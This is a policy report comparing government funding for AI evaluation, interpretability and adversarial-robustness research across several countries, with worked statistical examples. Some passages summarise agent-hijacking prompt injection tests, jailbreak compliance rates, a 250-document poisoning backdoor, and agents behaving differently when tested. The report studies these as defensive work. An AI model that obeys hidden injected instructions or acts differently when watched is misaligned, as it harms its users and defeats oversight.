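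National authorities enforce other parts of the law and may struggle to fund that work. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* quotes Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, as saying that "most member states are almost broke" and that they were losing technical experts to companies.

### What €9 million of evaluation includes

In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for help with this work. According to the Future of Life Institute, the contract is worth €9,080,000 and is divided into six lots. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. The sixth covers software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents, roughly what AISI already provides free as Inspect.

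The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the tender notice, lists similar tasks for the five risk lots, though their scope varies:

- Hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how harm could happen, and set thresholds for concern.
- Develop new tests that only the Commission can use, and fit existing public tests into the same framework.
- Write a standard procedure and a report template for risk assessments.
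- Carry out more complex evaluations on request, such as red-teaming and uplift studies.
- Brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents, and ways of getting models to show their full abilities.

An uplift study measures how much an AI system helps people do something harmful. Researchers give one group the AI system and another only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, then compare how many complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Suppose 20% of the second group succeed and 34% of the group with AI. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

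√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 50) ≈ 0.088

so the 14-point gap is only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance. With 200 people in each group it would be 3.2, which is convincing.

A study with 400 participants would use up much of the budget. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, puts the CBRN lot at €1.8 million. The contract runs for three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), so it is worth at most €600,000 a year. At an assumed €1,000 per person, the study would cost €400,000. The Commission will have to either choose very few such studies or accept less certain answers.

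The winning group includes FAR.AI, a California nonprofit that does red-teaming; SecureBio, which assesses biological threats; SaferAI; and three subcontractors. The Commission has hired American expertise to test models, while its €21.2 million security call excludes organizations under American control. Both choices are defensible, since an enforcement office needs the best testers available now and a research program is partly meant to train Europeans. But a group led from California would probably be no use to the Commission in a serious trade dispute over American models.

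Keeping the new tests private also makes sense, because a developer could train a model on published questions and raise its score without making it safer. But outside researchers then cannot check the tests for mistakes.

The Horizon Europe topic *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* (CORDIS) calls for sample benchmarks that both developers and officials can use, and lists interpretability among its research areas. The topic had a budget of €7 million and received 28 proposals, according to HaDEA's *Horizon Europe Digital Call 2025* (2025).

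KnoWare, a project from the same group of 2025 calls, closely fits this description. CORDIS explains that it will look for early signs of an ability before the full ability appears, and use explainable AI to make gradual improvement visible. A pass-or-fail test can hide such progress. Suppose an agent must complete ten steps in a row, each with the same chance of success. Its chance of finishing the whole task is

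- 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1% if it gets each step right half the time
- 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% if it gets each step right 80% of the time
- 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% if it gets each step right 95% of the time

Counting only finished tasks shows almost no progress and then a sudden leap, even though the agent was improving at every stage. Counting completed steps would have given warning of the leap. SINTEF, the Norwegian institute that leads KnoWare, says the project has 13 partners and runs until 2029. The models it was designed to assess will be obsolete by then, so its plan to update the test tasks as models improve is essential.

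### Canada's small, short grants

Canada's government committed C$50 million over five years to AI safety in April 2024 and launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI, also the initials of the American center) that November. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024), from the Canadian research organization CIFAR, describes two research programs. The National Research Council runs one on government priorities such as cybersecurity and national security. CIFAR received C$27 million for the other, which supports academics. That leaves C$23 million for the council's research and the institute itself.

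The first ten academic projects each received C$100,000 for one year, enough to support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). A professor who has to advertise a job first may lose several months of that year. The total for 2025 was C$2.4 million for 12 projects (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*), so the other two shared about C$1.4 million. CIFAR has since committed C$1 million to Canadian projects in Britain's Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

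infonews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* describes several of the first ten. Yoshua Bengio leads one on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. The misleading explanations that Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 show why this is worth studying. Another project aims to stop models from memorizing private information in their training data, which an attacker might extract by asking the right questions. A tool to detect foreign interference was also on the list. It is a use of AI, and testing or explaining models may be only a small part of it.

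In an interview for *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025), the program's co-directors said they chose to begin with current and emerging risks rather than possible threats to humanity's survival. A later group of eight projects moved further toward social questions. According to CIFAR, their topics include Indigenous control of data and how to certify AI for professional roles. Certification will require evaluations, but a project on it may spend most of its money on law and institutions.

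### China pays for explanations that improve the models

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) has a major research plan on "interpretable and generalizable" AI, one of 17 such programs in 2026 according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026). NSFC's official guide for applicants, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), describes poor robustness and poor interpretability as basic problems of deep learning. NSFC planned to fund about five projects at 2 million yuan each and four at 3 million to 5 million each, for a total of 22 million to 30 million yuan (about $3 million to $4 million) in direct costs over three years.

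Most of that money is for other research. Of the 11 research directions in the guide, only one is mainly about how neural networks work. The others include designing fusion reactors, analyzing pathology slides and building aircraft engines. In these projects, "interpretable" often means that a model is consistent with known laws of physics, which is useful to an engineer but does little to explain why a chatbot gave a certain answer.

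The direction on neural networks calls for serious basic science. Researchers must explain why performance improves predictably with scale, why a model's error sometimes jumps during training, and what makes a model memorize examples or reason from them, and they must test their explanations on models with at least a billion parameters. They must also design a new type of network and show that it outperforms a standard one after training on at least 30 billion tokens. By contrast, NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program required more than better performance.

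A grant of 3 million to 5 million yuan can cover that experiment. By the estimate used for the EU's limit, training a billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens takes

6 × 1 billion × 30 billion = 1.8 × 10²⁰

operations, or a few days on one leading chip. It is also about 55,000 times less than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

The plan has become smaller and more concentrated. NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* (2022) offered 20 to 25 grants of about 0.8 million yuan and six to eight of about 3 million, for a total of 34 million to 44 million yuan. The 2026 guide offers no small grants, which let a funder try many ideas.

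None of the plan's 11 directions is about attacks. Chinese defense and security agencies may fund that research separately, so the plan doesn't show how much China spends on it. The country's national AI megaproject has different priorities. Its office announced six two-year tasks in *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026). The first is to build AI agents that propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyze the results.

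### Singapore, Japan and South Korea

Singapore, Japan and South Korea have mostly built testing capacity inside existing institutions. Singapore opened a S$50 million Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022, partly to develop ways of analyzing data without revealing it, and made the center its AI safety institute two years later. Japan set up its own institute within a government technology agency in February 2024 and published guides to evaluation and red-teaming that September. South Korea opened its institute within a national electronics research institute in November 2024.

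A national tester can cover things that foreign developers may neglect, most obviously language. A safeguard that reliably blocks a request in English may miss the same request in Korean or Malay. In 2025 Singapore led an exercise in which participants from several countries, including Japan and South Korea, tested models' safeguards in ten languages. Judging whether an answer is harmful takes fluent speakers of each language, and no single institute employs enough of them.

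### What each government is buying

| Program | Amount | Period | Share clearly devoted to evaluation, interpretability or attacks | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: 2021 trustworthy AI topic | €36m | 2021 call | Unclear; transparency was one of five areas | Basic science |
| EU: ELSA | €7.4m, plus €2.5m from Britain and Switzerland | 2022–2026 | Most | Basic science and security |
| EU: Security of robust AI systems | €12m or €15m | 2023 call | Nearly all | Security |
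| EU: Explainable and Robust AI | €15m | 2024 call | Most | Basic science |
| EU: General-purpose AI assessment | €7m | 2025 call | All | Basic science and compliance |
| EU: AI Office tender | €9.1m | Three years for the CBRN lot | All | Legal compliance |
| EU: AI security call | €21.2m | 2026 call | Most; some is for privacy | Security |
| EU: Product testing facilities | Over €220m | From 2023 | Unclear; mostly tests of products | Industrial testing |
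| Canada: AI safety | C$50m | Five years from 2024 | Unclear; C$2.4m for 12 mixed projects in 2025 | Basic science and security |
| China: NSFC explainable AI | 22m–30m yuan | 2027–2029 | 3m–5m yuan, for one direction of 11 | Basic science |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | S$50m | From 2022 | Unclear; includes privacy technology | National testing capacity |

The six EU items marked "most," "nearly all" or "all" in the fourth column total roughly €72 million to €75 million, in awards and calls spread over about five years. AISI had a similar amount for 2025/26 alone, £66 million (about €76 million at €1.15 to the pound). The EU's €220 million for product testing is about three times the total for the six items.

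The EU AI Office has the strongest legal right of any regulator to inspect frontier models, but it has bought fairly little outside help to do so. If all six lots of its tender run for three years, they will cost about €3 million a year. Britain's original plan gave AISI around 20 times as much, without comparable powers. This comparison somewhat understates the EU's effort because it leaves out the AI Office's own staff, who also design tests and evaluation methods, according to the EU AI Office (2026).

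## 2025–2026: US budget disputes and the AI Forge program

In 2025 and 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. It also told DARPA to start a program on interpretability and robustness, and asked for more money for CAISI, the center at NIST that tests AI models. Congress has so far refused most of the cuts, but the requests have left university researchers unsure how much money NSF will have from one year to the next.

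### Requested, enacted and spent

The president requests a budget for each agency, committees in the House and Senate write their own bills, and Congress eventually enacts a final figure. The fiscal year starts on October 1, often before Congress has finished. These are the figures for NSF and for NIST's laboratory programs, which include CAISI:

| Fiscal year and stage | NSF | NIST laboratory programs |
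|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $9.06bn | $857m |
| 2026, requested | $3.9bn | $757m |
| 2026, enacted | $8.75bn | $844m |
| 2027, requested | $4.0bn | $729m |
| 2027, House committee | $7.0bn | $725m |
| 2027, Senate draft | $8.8bn | $1.1bn for all of NIST |

For fiscal 2026, the House committee proposed $7.0 billion for NSF and the Senate committee proposed $9.0 billion, according to Skinner, who writes for the innovation policy group SSTI. The final figure was $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*. Both chambers passed it in January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year.

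Funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell by 1.6% in fiscal 2026, although the agency's total budget rose 60%, from $1,157 million in fiscal 2025 to $1,847 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that $663 million of the new total was for outside projects that members of Congress had picked.

The dispute over fiscal 2027 has followed a similar course. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 32–28 for a bill that gives NSF $7 billion, a 20% cut (AERA, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*, 2026). Senate appropriators published their draft only on November 12. It gives NSF $8.8 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, and McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) describes the increase as modest. The increase is at most about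 1% over fiscal 2026, so NSF's budget would probably shrink slightly after inflation.

In early December neither bill was law, and the agencies were running on a continuing resolution, a temporary measure that generally holds spending near the previous year's level. It was due to expire on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. If Congress split the difference between the chambers as it did for fiscal 2026, NSF would get about $8.6 billion, but one earlier compromise is weak evidence that it will do so again.

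Researchers can also lose funding while NSF's enacted budget stays the same, as happened in 2025. In April, NSF began canceling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including projects on diversity and on misinformation, and it ended more than 1,500 within a few months. Education research lost the most. That summer, during a dispute between the Trump administration and the University of California, Los Angeles, NSF suspended about 300 of the university's grants, worth $108 million. A federal judge later ordered the agency to restore them.

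The number of laboratories an agency can fund with the budget Congress gives it also depends on when it pays its grants. Suppose an agency has $10 million for new three-year grants of $800,000 each. If it pays one year at a time, it can start 37 projects now and owe the remaining two years' payments later. If it pays each grant in full at the start, it can afford only 12.

### CAISI's money and staff

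The Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI in fiscal 2026. It allowed CAISI up to $10 million but set no minimum.

For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for a large increase. Gates and Szakal report that CAISI's budget would rise from $11 million to $28 million, while the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives the new total as $27 million. The difference seems to come from about $0.95 million in routine adjustments to NIST's AI budget, which Gates and Szakal count as part of CAISI's increase. The request also includes 34 new positions for NIST's AI work. At an assumed $250,000 for each person's salary and benefits, they would cost

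34 × $250,000 = $8.5 million

and leave roughly half of CAISI's $16 million increase for computing, contracts and other costs. Under the same request, NIST would spend $28 million less on quantum technology and $19 million less on biotechnology.

CAISI is small even for a government testing institute. Britain originally planned to give AISI £60 million in 2026/27, which is about $80 million at $1.33 to the pound, or seven times CAISI's current budget. With the full increase, CAISI would still have about a third of AISI's planned amount.

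A House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the center into law so that a future administration could not simply close it. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law. The $20 million is less than the administration requested for the first of those years.

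Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. That cap could matter as much as the budget, since people who can attack a frontier model are scarce and AI companies pay them far more than the government does. The committee voted 29–0 to approve a companion bill that would make the National AI Research Resource permanent.

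### What CAISI's testers have found

Like AISI, CAISI tests closed models by agreement with their developers. Some of its most useful work has been on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. In January 2025 its staff tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated workplace. The strongest attack in the existing public test worked 11% of the time. New attacks, which the staff developed with help from British testers, worked 81% of the time on the same tasks, so a developer who had used only the public test would have underestimated the risk.

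Later that year CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a hijacking attack could take over the agent's session about half the time and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them. Because it led to a repair, this finding justifies public testing better than a score does.

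CAISI's published comparisons are harder to interpret. In September 2025 it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The gap is too large to be due to chance. But CAISI ran DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own machines, while some of the American models were commercial products whose developers may add filters around the model. CAISI's official purposes also include promoting American AI abroad. Its results may still be accurate, but outside researchers have good reason to repeat the comparisons, and they can at least repeat the DeepSeek tests because those models' weights are open.

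### What the AI Action Plan asked for

The White House set out its wishes for the field in July 2025, in a plan for AI policy that AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. The plan concedes that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and treats this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defense and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends:

- a DARPA program, with CAISI and NSF, on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness
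- priority for the same three subjects in the next national research plan for AI
- a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness and security flaws
- guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations
- research on the science of measuring AI systems, led by NIST, NSF, the Department of Energy and other science agencies
- meetings at least twice a year, under CAISI, for agencies and researchers to compare methods
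- testbeds where researchers can try AI systems in secure, realistic settings, such as farms and hospitals

It also directs CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party positions. The DeepSeek report followed about two months later.

The plan came with no budget. The White House could direct agencies to run programs, but only Congress could fund them, and at the time the White House was asking Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half. The items that have progressed furthest are those that suited an agency with its own money. DARPA held its first workshop for the new program six months after the plan appeared. Sixteen months after the plan appeared, Congress had still not approved the increase for CAISI, which the administration had justified by citing the plan.

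### SABER attacks whole systems

DARPA already had two related programs. One of them, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is building a red team that can attack military AI under realistic conditions, starting with autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. Its testers can combine attacks on the AI model with hacking, radio jamming and physical tricks.

The combination can change the result completely. Suppose a pattern painted on a truck's roof hides it from a drone's image classifier in 90% of laboratory photographs. In the field, the drone's camera gets a clear view of the pattern on only half of its passes, and a human operator watching the video notices the truck two times out of three. The attack then succeeds on

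0.9 × 0.5 × ⅓ = 15%

of passes. If the attacker also jams the video link, the operator can't help, and the rate rises to 45%. A test of the classifier alone would give 90%, and a test of the painted truck alone 15%, so neither describes what a capable enemy could do.

GARD, DARPA's earlier robustness program, gave away its testing tools. SABER is less likely to share its results, because a list of attacks that work on a military drone would be as helpful to an enemy as to the drone's designers. University researchers may therefore learn little from the government's most realistic tests.

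### AIQ looks for guarantees

DARPA announced AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) in 2024. The program funds mathematical research meant to replace test scores with guarantees about what an AI system can do, on both single problems and whole classes of problems.

There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, so a tester can check them all. If the model gets every one right, and always gives the same answer to the same question, the tester can be certain that it adds two-digit numbers correctly. With ten-digit numbers there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ sums, which would take more than two million years to check at a million per second. A tester can try a sample, but the model might still fail on an untested type, such as sums with a long run of carried digits. To guarantee that it gets every ten-digit sum right, someone has to prove something about the procedure the model uses, which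 makes interpretability part of the evaluation.

Real abilities are much harder to define than addition. Nobody can list every possible request to "summarize this intelligence report" or state exactly which summaries are correct. No public guarantee of this kind covers a general ability of a frontier model, and guarantees may prove practical only for narrow tasks with clear rules.

DARPA also funds more conventional measurement of language models, including a project by the University of Maryland and New York University to build benchmarks for accuracy and robustness (*UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*).

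### How AI Forge chooses its projects

The AI Action Plan requested AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF run with CAISI. A workshop in January 2026 produced the program's research challenges. DARPA then asked universities what they could offer and received nearly 130 responses by the June deadline. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, which operates the program's website, lists 13 government sponsors. All but NSF and CAISI are defense or intelligence bodies.

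A university may submit only one proposal in each round, on one challenge, in five pages, so a university with many interested professors has to hold an internal competition first. A Governing Council picks some of the teams to present at a Pitch Day, and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. The team has 12 months before it must demonstrate its results to the council, which is very quick by the standards of a research grant.

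The size of the projects needs some care. Matthew Marge, who manages the program, confirmed DARPA's range of $750,000 to $3 million or higher in a letter that appears in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. But GovSignals reports a cap of $1.5 million in the first round, including salaries and overhead. The widely quoted $3 million was therefore out of reach for the first applicants. Computing is separate, and teams ask for it as cloud time or credits for using models. With overhead at 50%, a $1.5 million project has

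$1,500,000 ÷ 1.5 = $1 million

for a year of research, more than five times what the largest Foundation project in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program had for a year.

There is no public sign that AI Forge has paid for any research yet. In August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The first round has closed, according to DARPA's forum site, but DARPA's program page lists no winners. DARPA has said it expects to make several awards at a time. If all 129 institutions applied and six won, the success rate would be under 5%, lower than the rate at Britain's Alignment Project.

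### The research challenges

DARPA has published 15 challenges, which it plans to revise every six months. Five concern interpretability and five adversarial robustness:

| Interpretability | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations that predict a model's behavior | Resistance to poisoned training data |
| Black-box analysis of failures in long tasks | Defenses against attackers who adapt |
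| Explanations produced automatically | Protection for groups of AI agents |
| Explanations of an agent's plans and actions | Protection for models that keep learning in use |
| Evaluation of AI systems that do science | Credible benchmarks for robustness |

The third area, AI control, has five more challenges. One version of the forum's front page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, lists AI assurance as a fourth area, which may be an early result of the planned revisions.

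**Causal interpretability.** DARPA complains that many methods show only that a feature "mattered," meaning it was active when the model made a decision. Suppose a model sorts photographs of trucks into military and civilian, and one feature is active in 90% of the photographs the model labels military. The feature might respond to camouflage paint, or to mud if most of the military trucks in the training photographs were on dirt roads.

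DARPA wants explanations that hold up when tested by experiment. A researcher can switch the feature off and run 1,000 pictures again. If 700 labels change, the feature is a cause of the model's decisions, and if only 20 change, it has little effect. The researcher can then edit the mud out of some pictures to see whether the feature responds to mud. If it does, the explanation predicts that the model will miss army trucks parked in a city, and someone can check that before an operator relies on the model there.

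Disabling parts of a model can also give misleading results. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when they disabled one layer of a language model, a later layer often partly compensated. A feature may therefore be important when present even if removing it changes few labels. Researchers would also have to find the parts that compensate, and nobody has an efficient way to do that in a very large model.

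**Black-box analysis of long failures.** An agent may work through hundreds of steps before anyone notices a mistake, and the people investigating may not have access to the model's weights. Imagine an agent that manages spare parts for a military depot. At step 200 it orders the wrong part for 40 aircraft. If the investigators saved the agent's memory and surroundings along the way, they can restart it many times from different points:

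- From step 50, it makes the wrong order in 2 of 20 runs.
- From step 60, it makes the wrong order in 17 of 20 runs.

Something between those steps made the failure likely, perhaps a misread part number that the agent wrote in its notes. The investigators can correct the note, restart from step 60 and see whether the failures stop.

This works only if they can restore everything the agent was interacting with, and they can't undo a supplier's reply to an email. Some failures also develop gradually, with no single bad step. DARPA is also asking for reliable records of what deployed agents do, which all of this work requires.

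**Predictive evaluation.** DARPA lists this challenge under control, though it is about testing. A fixed benchmark may say little about how an agent will perform in real use, and a capable agent may notice that it is in a test and behave differently. Rare disasters are a further problem. If an agent completes 1,000 test missions without a disaster, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below

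3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

At 10,000 missions a day, a disaster rate of up to 0.3% still allows up to 30 disasters a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million runs without a disaster.

They can do better by causing trouble on purpose, which DARPA calls interventional evaluation. Say a certain sensor fails on one mission in 10,000, and the agent causes a disaster on 2% of the missions where it does. The overall rate is

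0.0001 × 0.02 = 2 in a million

and ordinary testing would need about 500,000 missions to produce a single example. If testers break the sensor in every run, they can expect 20 disasters in 1,000 runs, then use the known failure rate of the sensor to work out the overall risk. The answer covers only the kinds of trouble that testers think of, and they need a realistic estimate of how often each one happens. An intelligent enemy would make a nonsense of that estimate by breaking the sensor every time.

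**Resistance to poisoned data.** Developers train language models on so much text from the internet that they can't check it all. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model, and that the number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. An attacker doesn't need to control a fixed percentage of the data, so training on more clean text gives little protection. DARPA's challenge is based on the assumption that some bad data will get into the training set.

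One approach is to put a limit on how much any document can influence the result. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, who is also on the Maryland team with the DARPA award, published a version of it in 2020. Split the training data into 1,001 separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote. Each poisoned document that an attacker adds ends up in one part, so it can corrupt at most one model. If 700 models vote that a file is harmless and 301 that it is malicious, the attacker has to change 200 votes to reverse the result:

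700 − 200 = 500 and 301 + 200 = 501

The decision is therefore provably safe against any 199 added documents, but 250 would be enough to break this guarantee. Training 1,001 frontier models is also infeasible, and each would be much worse because it would see only a thousandth of the data. The method shows that such proofs are possible, but they are far from useful for the models that DARPA cares about.

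**Credible robustness benchmarks.** An official who has to approve a military AI system needs to know how it holds up against a determined attacker, and a single score rarely gives that. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time. If the attacker can try 50 times and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

so the same system could be described as 95% or 8% secure. CAISI's predecessor saw a milder version of this in its hijacking tests, in which 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

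DARPA therefore wants common definitions of what an attacker can know and do, scores that remain valid when attackers adapt, and test methods that others can repeat with the same result. The last two aims are in tension because a test is easiest to repeat when the attacks are fixed, and GARD's history suggests that designers soon learn to beat fixed attacks. A benchmark could instead standardize the attacker's time, budget and access, and let people invent new attacks each time. The scores would vary more, but they would be closer to what the official needs to know.

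### What researchers gain and lose from a defense sponsor

One argument for AI Forge is that DARPA can afford it. Congress funds DARPA through the defense bill, separately from NSF and NIST, and DARPA has over $4 billion a year. Twelve AI Forge projects at $1.5 million each would cost $18 million, less than 0.5% of DARPA's budget. A second argument is that, according to NSF, the program will combine academic researchers with the companies' models, computing and expertise. NSF's own shared service for interpretability research can offer only open-weight models.

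The people who posted Marge's letter on a forum popular with AI safety researchers want alignment research to reach the government and the military, and think this is more likely if officials take part from the start. The results should also be useful outside defense, since open-source licensing would let a hospital, for example, freely use a method that an AI Forge team developed to trace an agent's mistakes.

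The promise of access deserves some skepticism until the first projects begin. Causal interpretability requires white-box access, but credits for a commercial model normally provide only its outputs. Unless the companies grant more access, the interpretability teams will have to work on open-weight models, which they could have done without the program.

Critics can reply that the program narrows both which questions are studied and who may study them. DARPA justifies its topics by saying they lack immediate commercial payoff, but the companies helped choose them. One challenge is explicitly based on the position that the benefits of letting a military AI system learn continuously outweigh the risks. Researchers may propose ways to make this safer, but a proposal to study whether it is a good idea would be at a disadvantage. The 15 challenges also have no obvious place for large studies of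 how chatbots change people's political views, such as those AISI has done.

The program also restricts who can take part. Under the citizenship rule, a professor on an H-1B work visa can join a project as a researcher but cannot lead or co-lead it. More than half of the computer science doctorates awarded by US universities go to students on temporary visas, so the rule excludes many young faculty members who might otherwise lead such work. Foreign students can participate, but every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must file extra forms and get approval before the pitch stage. Researchers at national laboratories cannot participate, whatever their citizenship.

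How much these limits matter depends on what other funding is available. If Congress enacts something close to the Senate's figure, a professor whose visa rules out AI Forge, or whose question has no military interest, can still apply to NSF. The House figure would cut NSF by $1.75 billion, enough to fund 1,100 AI Forge projects at the first-round cap, and most of the cut would fall on fields unrelated to AI. Even if AI Forge were very successful, it could replace only a small part of that money, and only for the people and subjects it accepts.

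## How public funding changes the field

The papers and tools that come out of a public grant are easy to count, but some would have existed without it. Comparing grant winners with losers doesn't show how many, because reviewers try to pick the stronger teams, which would probably have produced more anyway. Economists therefore look for situations in which luck decided who got the money, and they have found good ones in medicine, energy and university research. No comparable study of an AI safety program seems to exist, so estimates of what public funding adds in this field depend heavily on how well those results apply to it.

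### Adding to other money or replacing it

When a public grant replaces a donor's funding for one project, the field may still gain, because the donor can spend the money on another project in the field.

The US Department of Energy gives small companies up to $150,000 to try out a new technology, and some later get up to $1 million more. Officials rank the applicants in each competition before they know how many grants the budget will cover. If it covers two, the second-ranked company gets a grant and the third-ranked company doesn't, though they are probably about equally good. The grant is therefore the likely cause of any later difference between them. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) applied this method to more than 4,500 companies that entered competitions between 1995 and 2013.

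The small grants increased winners' employment by about 19% and their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by about 250%. An early version of the research, Howell (2014), found that a grant raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. If the grants had crowded out private investors, that chance should have fallen. The $1 million grants did much less per dollar and had no measurable effect on jobs or revenue. Howell had to use a cruder comparison for them, but it should have made them look better than they were, so the weak result is fairly convincing. According to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, almost 40% of the companies that won the small grant never applied for the large one, and those that did apply tended to be weaker.

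Among the AI programs, AISI's Challenge Fund, which gives grants of £50,000 to £200,000, is the closest match to the grants Howell studied. But Howell's slides for the National Academies show that those grants had a bigger effect on venture capital for hardware companies than for software companies. A company with a new solar panel has to build one before an investor can judge it, while a company that tests chatbots can show its method on a laptop. Venture capital is also a poor measure of success for safety tests, since the most useful ones may have few paying customers.

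*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) tests for crowding out across a whole industry, using data on 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. NIH review panels rank applications within each science, and its institutes then combine the rankings and fund from the top until the money runs out. Equally good groups of applications can therefore receive different numbers of grants. If two research areas each have ten applications near the cutoff, each might expect five grants, but one may get seven and the other three. The study uses this luck to test whether areas that got more money than expected led to more patents by private companies.

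Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding produced 2.7 more private patents, or one for every $3.7 million. They counted company patents on related subjects even when those patents did not cite NIH-funded work. Any cuts companies made to their own research in response to the grants would have lowered this total, so the 2.7 patents are a net gain after any crowding out.

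Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so a funder who checks only the original goal would miss about half the benefit. Something similar is probably true of research on attacking image classifiers, which also taught people how to test defenses for language models. The effects were also slow. Only about 20% of the grants NIH made from 1980 to 1985 had contributed to a patent within ten years. The study is good evidence that public science can increase private research, but it is little help in estimating what $10 million for AI evaluation would produce, because AI research moves faster than drug development and AI developers rely on patents far less than drug companies do.

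Researchers can use funding cuts to measure how much private money replaces lost public money. In 2004 the US government reduced DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were paying for more university research. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues mention that decision and study what happened at 22 universities between 2001 and 2017 when federal funding for a narrow field temporarily fell by at least 40%. They followed about 18,000 people who had worked on grants and compared how outcomes changed for those whose field had a cut and for the rest.

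After a cut, researchers' private funding rose by 29% in fields that had any, but their total funding still fell by 14%. Take a researcher with $300,000 of federal money and $50,000 of private money. The total falls by $49,000 while private funding rises by $14,500, so federal funding must have fallen by $63,500. Private funders therefore replaced

14,500 ÷ 63,500 ≈ 23%

of the loss. The exact share depends on the starting mix, but crowding out on this evidence is real and partial.

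Publications fell by about 15%, mostly because researchers published fewer basic and highly cited papers. The chance of founding a high-tech startup fell by about 80% of its average, while the chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled. More than 40% of the company-owned patents belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected if funders and patents were matched at random.

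The study by Babina and colleagues is probably the most relevant of these to AI, because interpretability and attack research depends heavily on open publication. But its publication data come from PubMed, a medical database that leaves out most AI papers. AI researchers also have unusually good private options, so a funding cut may push them into company jobs, where they may publish less, before any company offers their university a grant.

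Acknowledgments in AI papers show roughly how much of the field receives public money. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 51% of papers acknowledged a public or nonprofit funder, 10% acknowledged funding from large technology companies, and the rest acknowledged no funder. At machine learning conferences, the public and nonprofit share was only 36%. These figures understate the companies' role, since employees seldom list their employer as a funder. They also don't show which papers would have been written without the funding.

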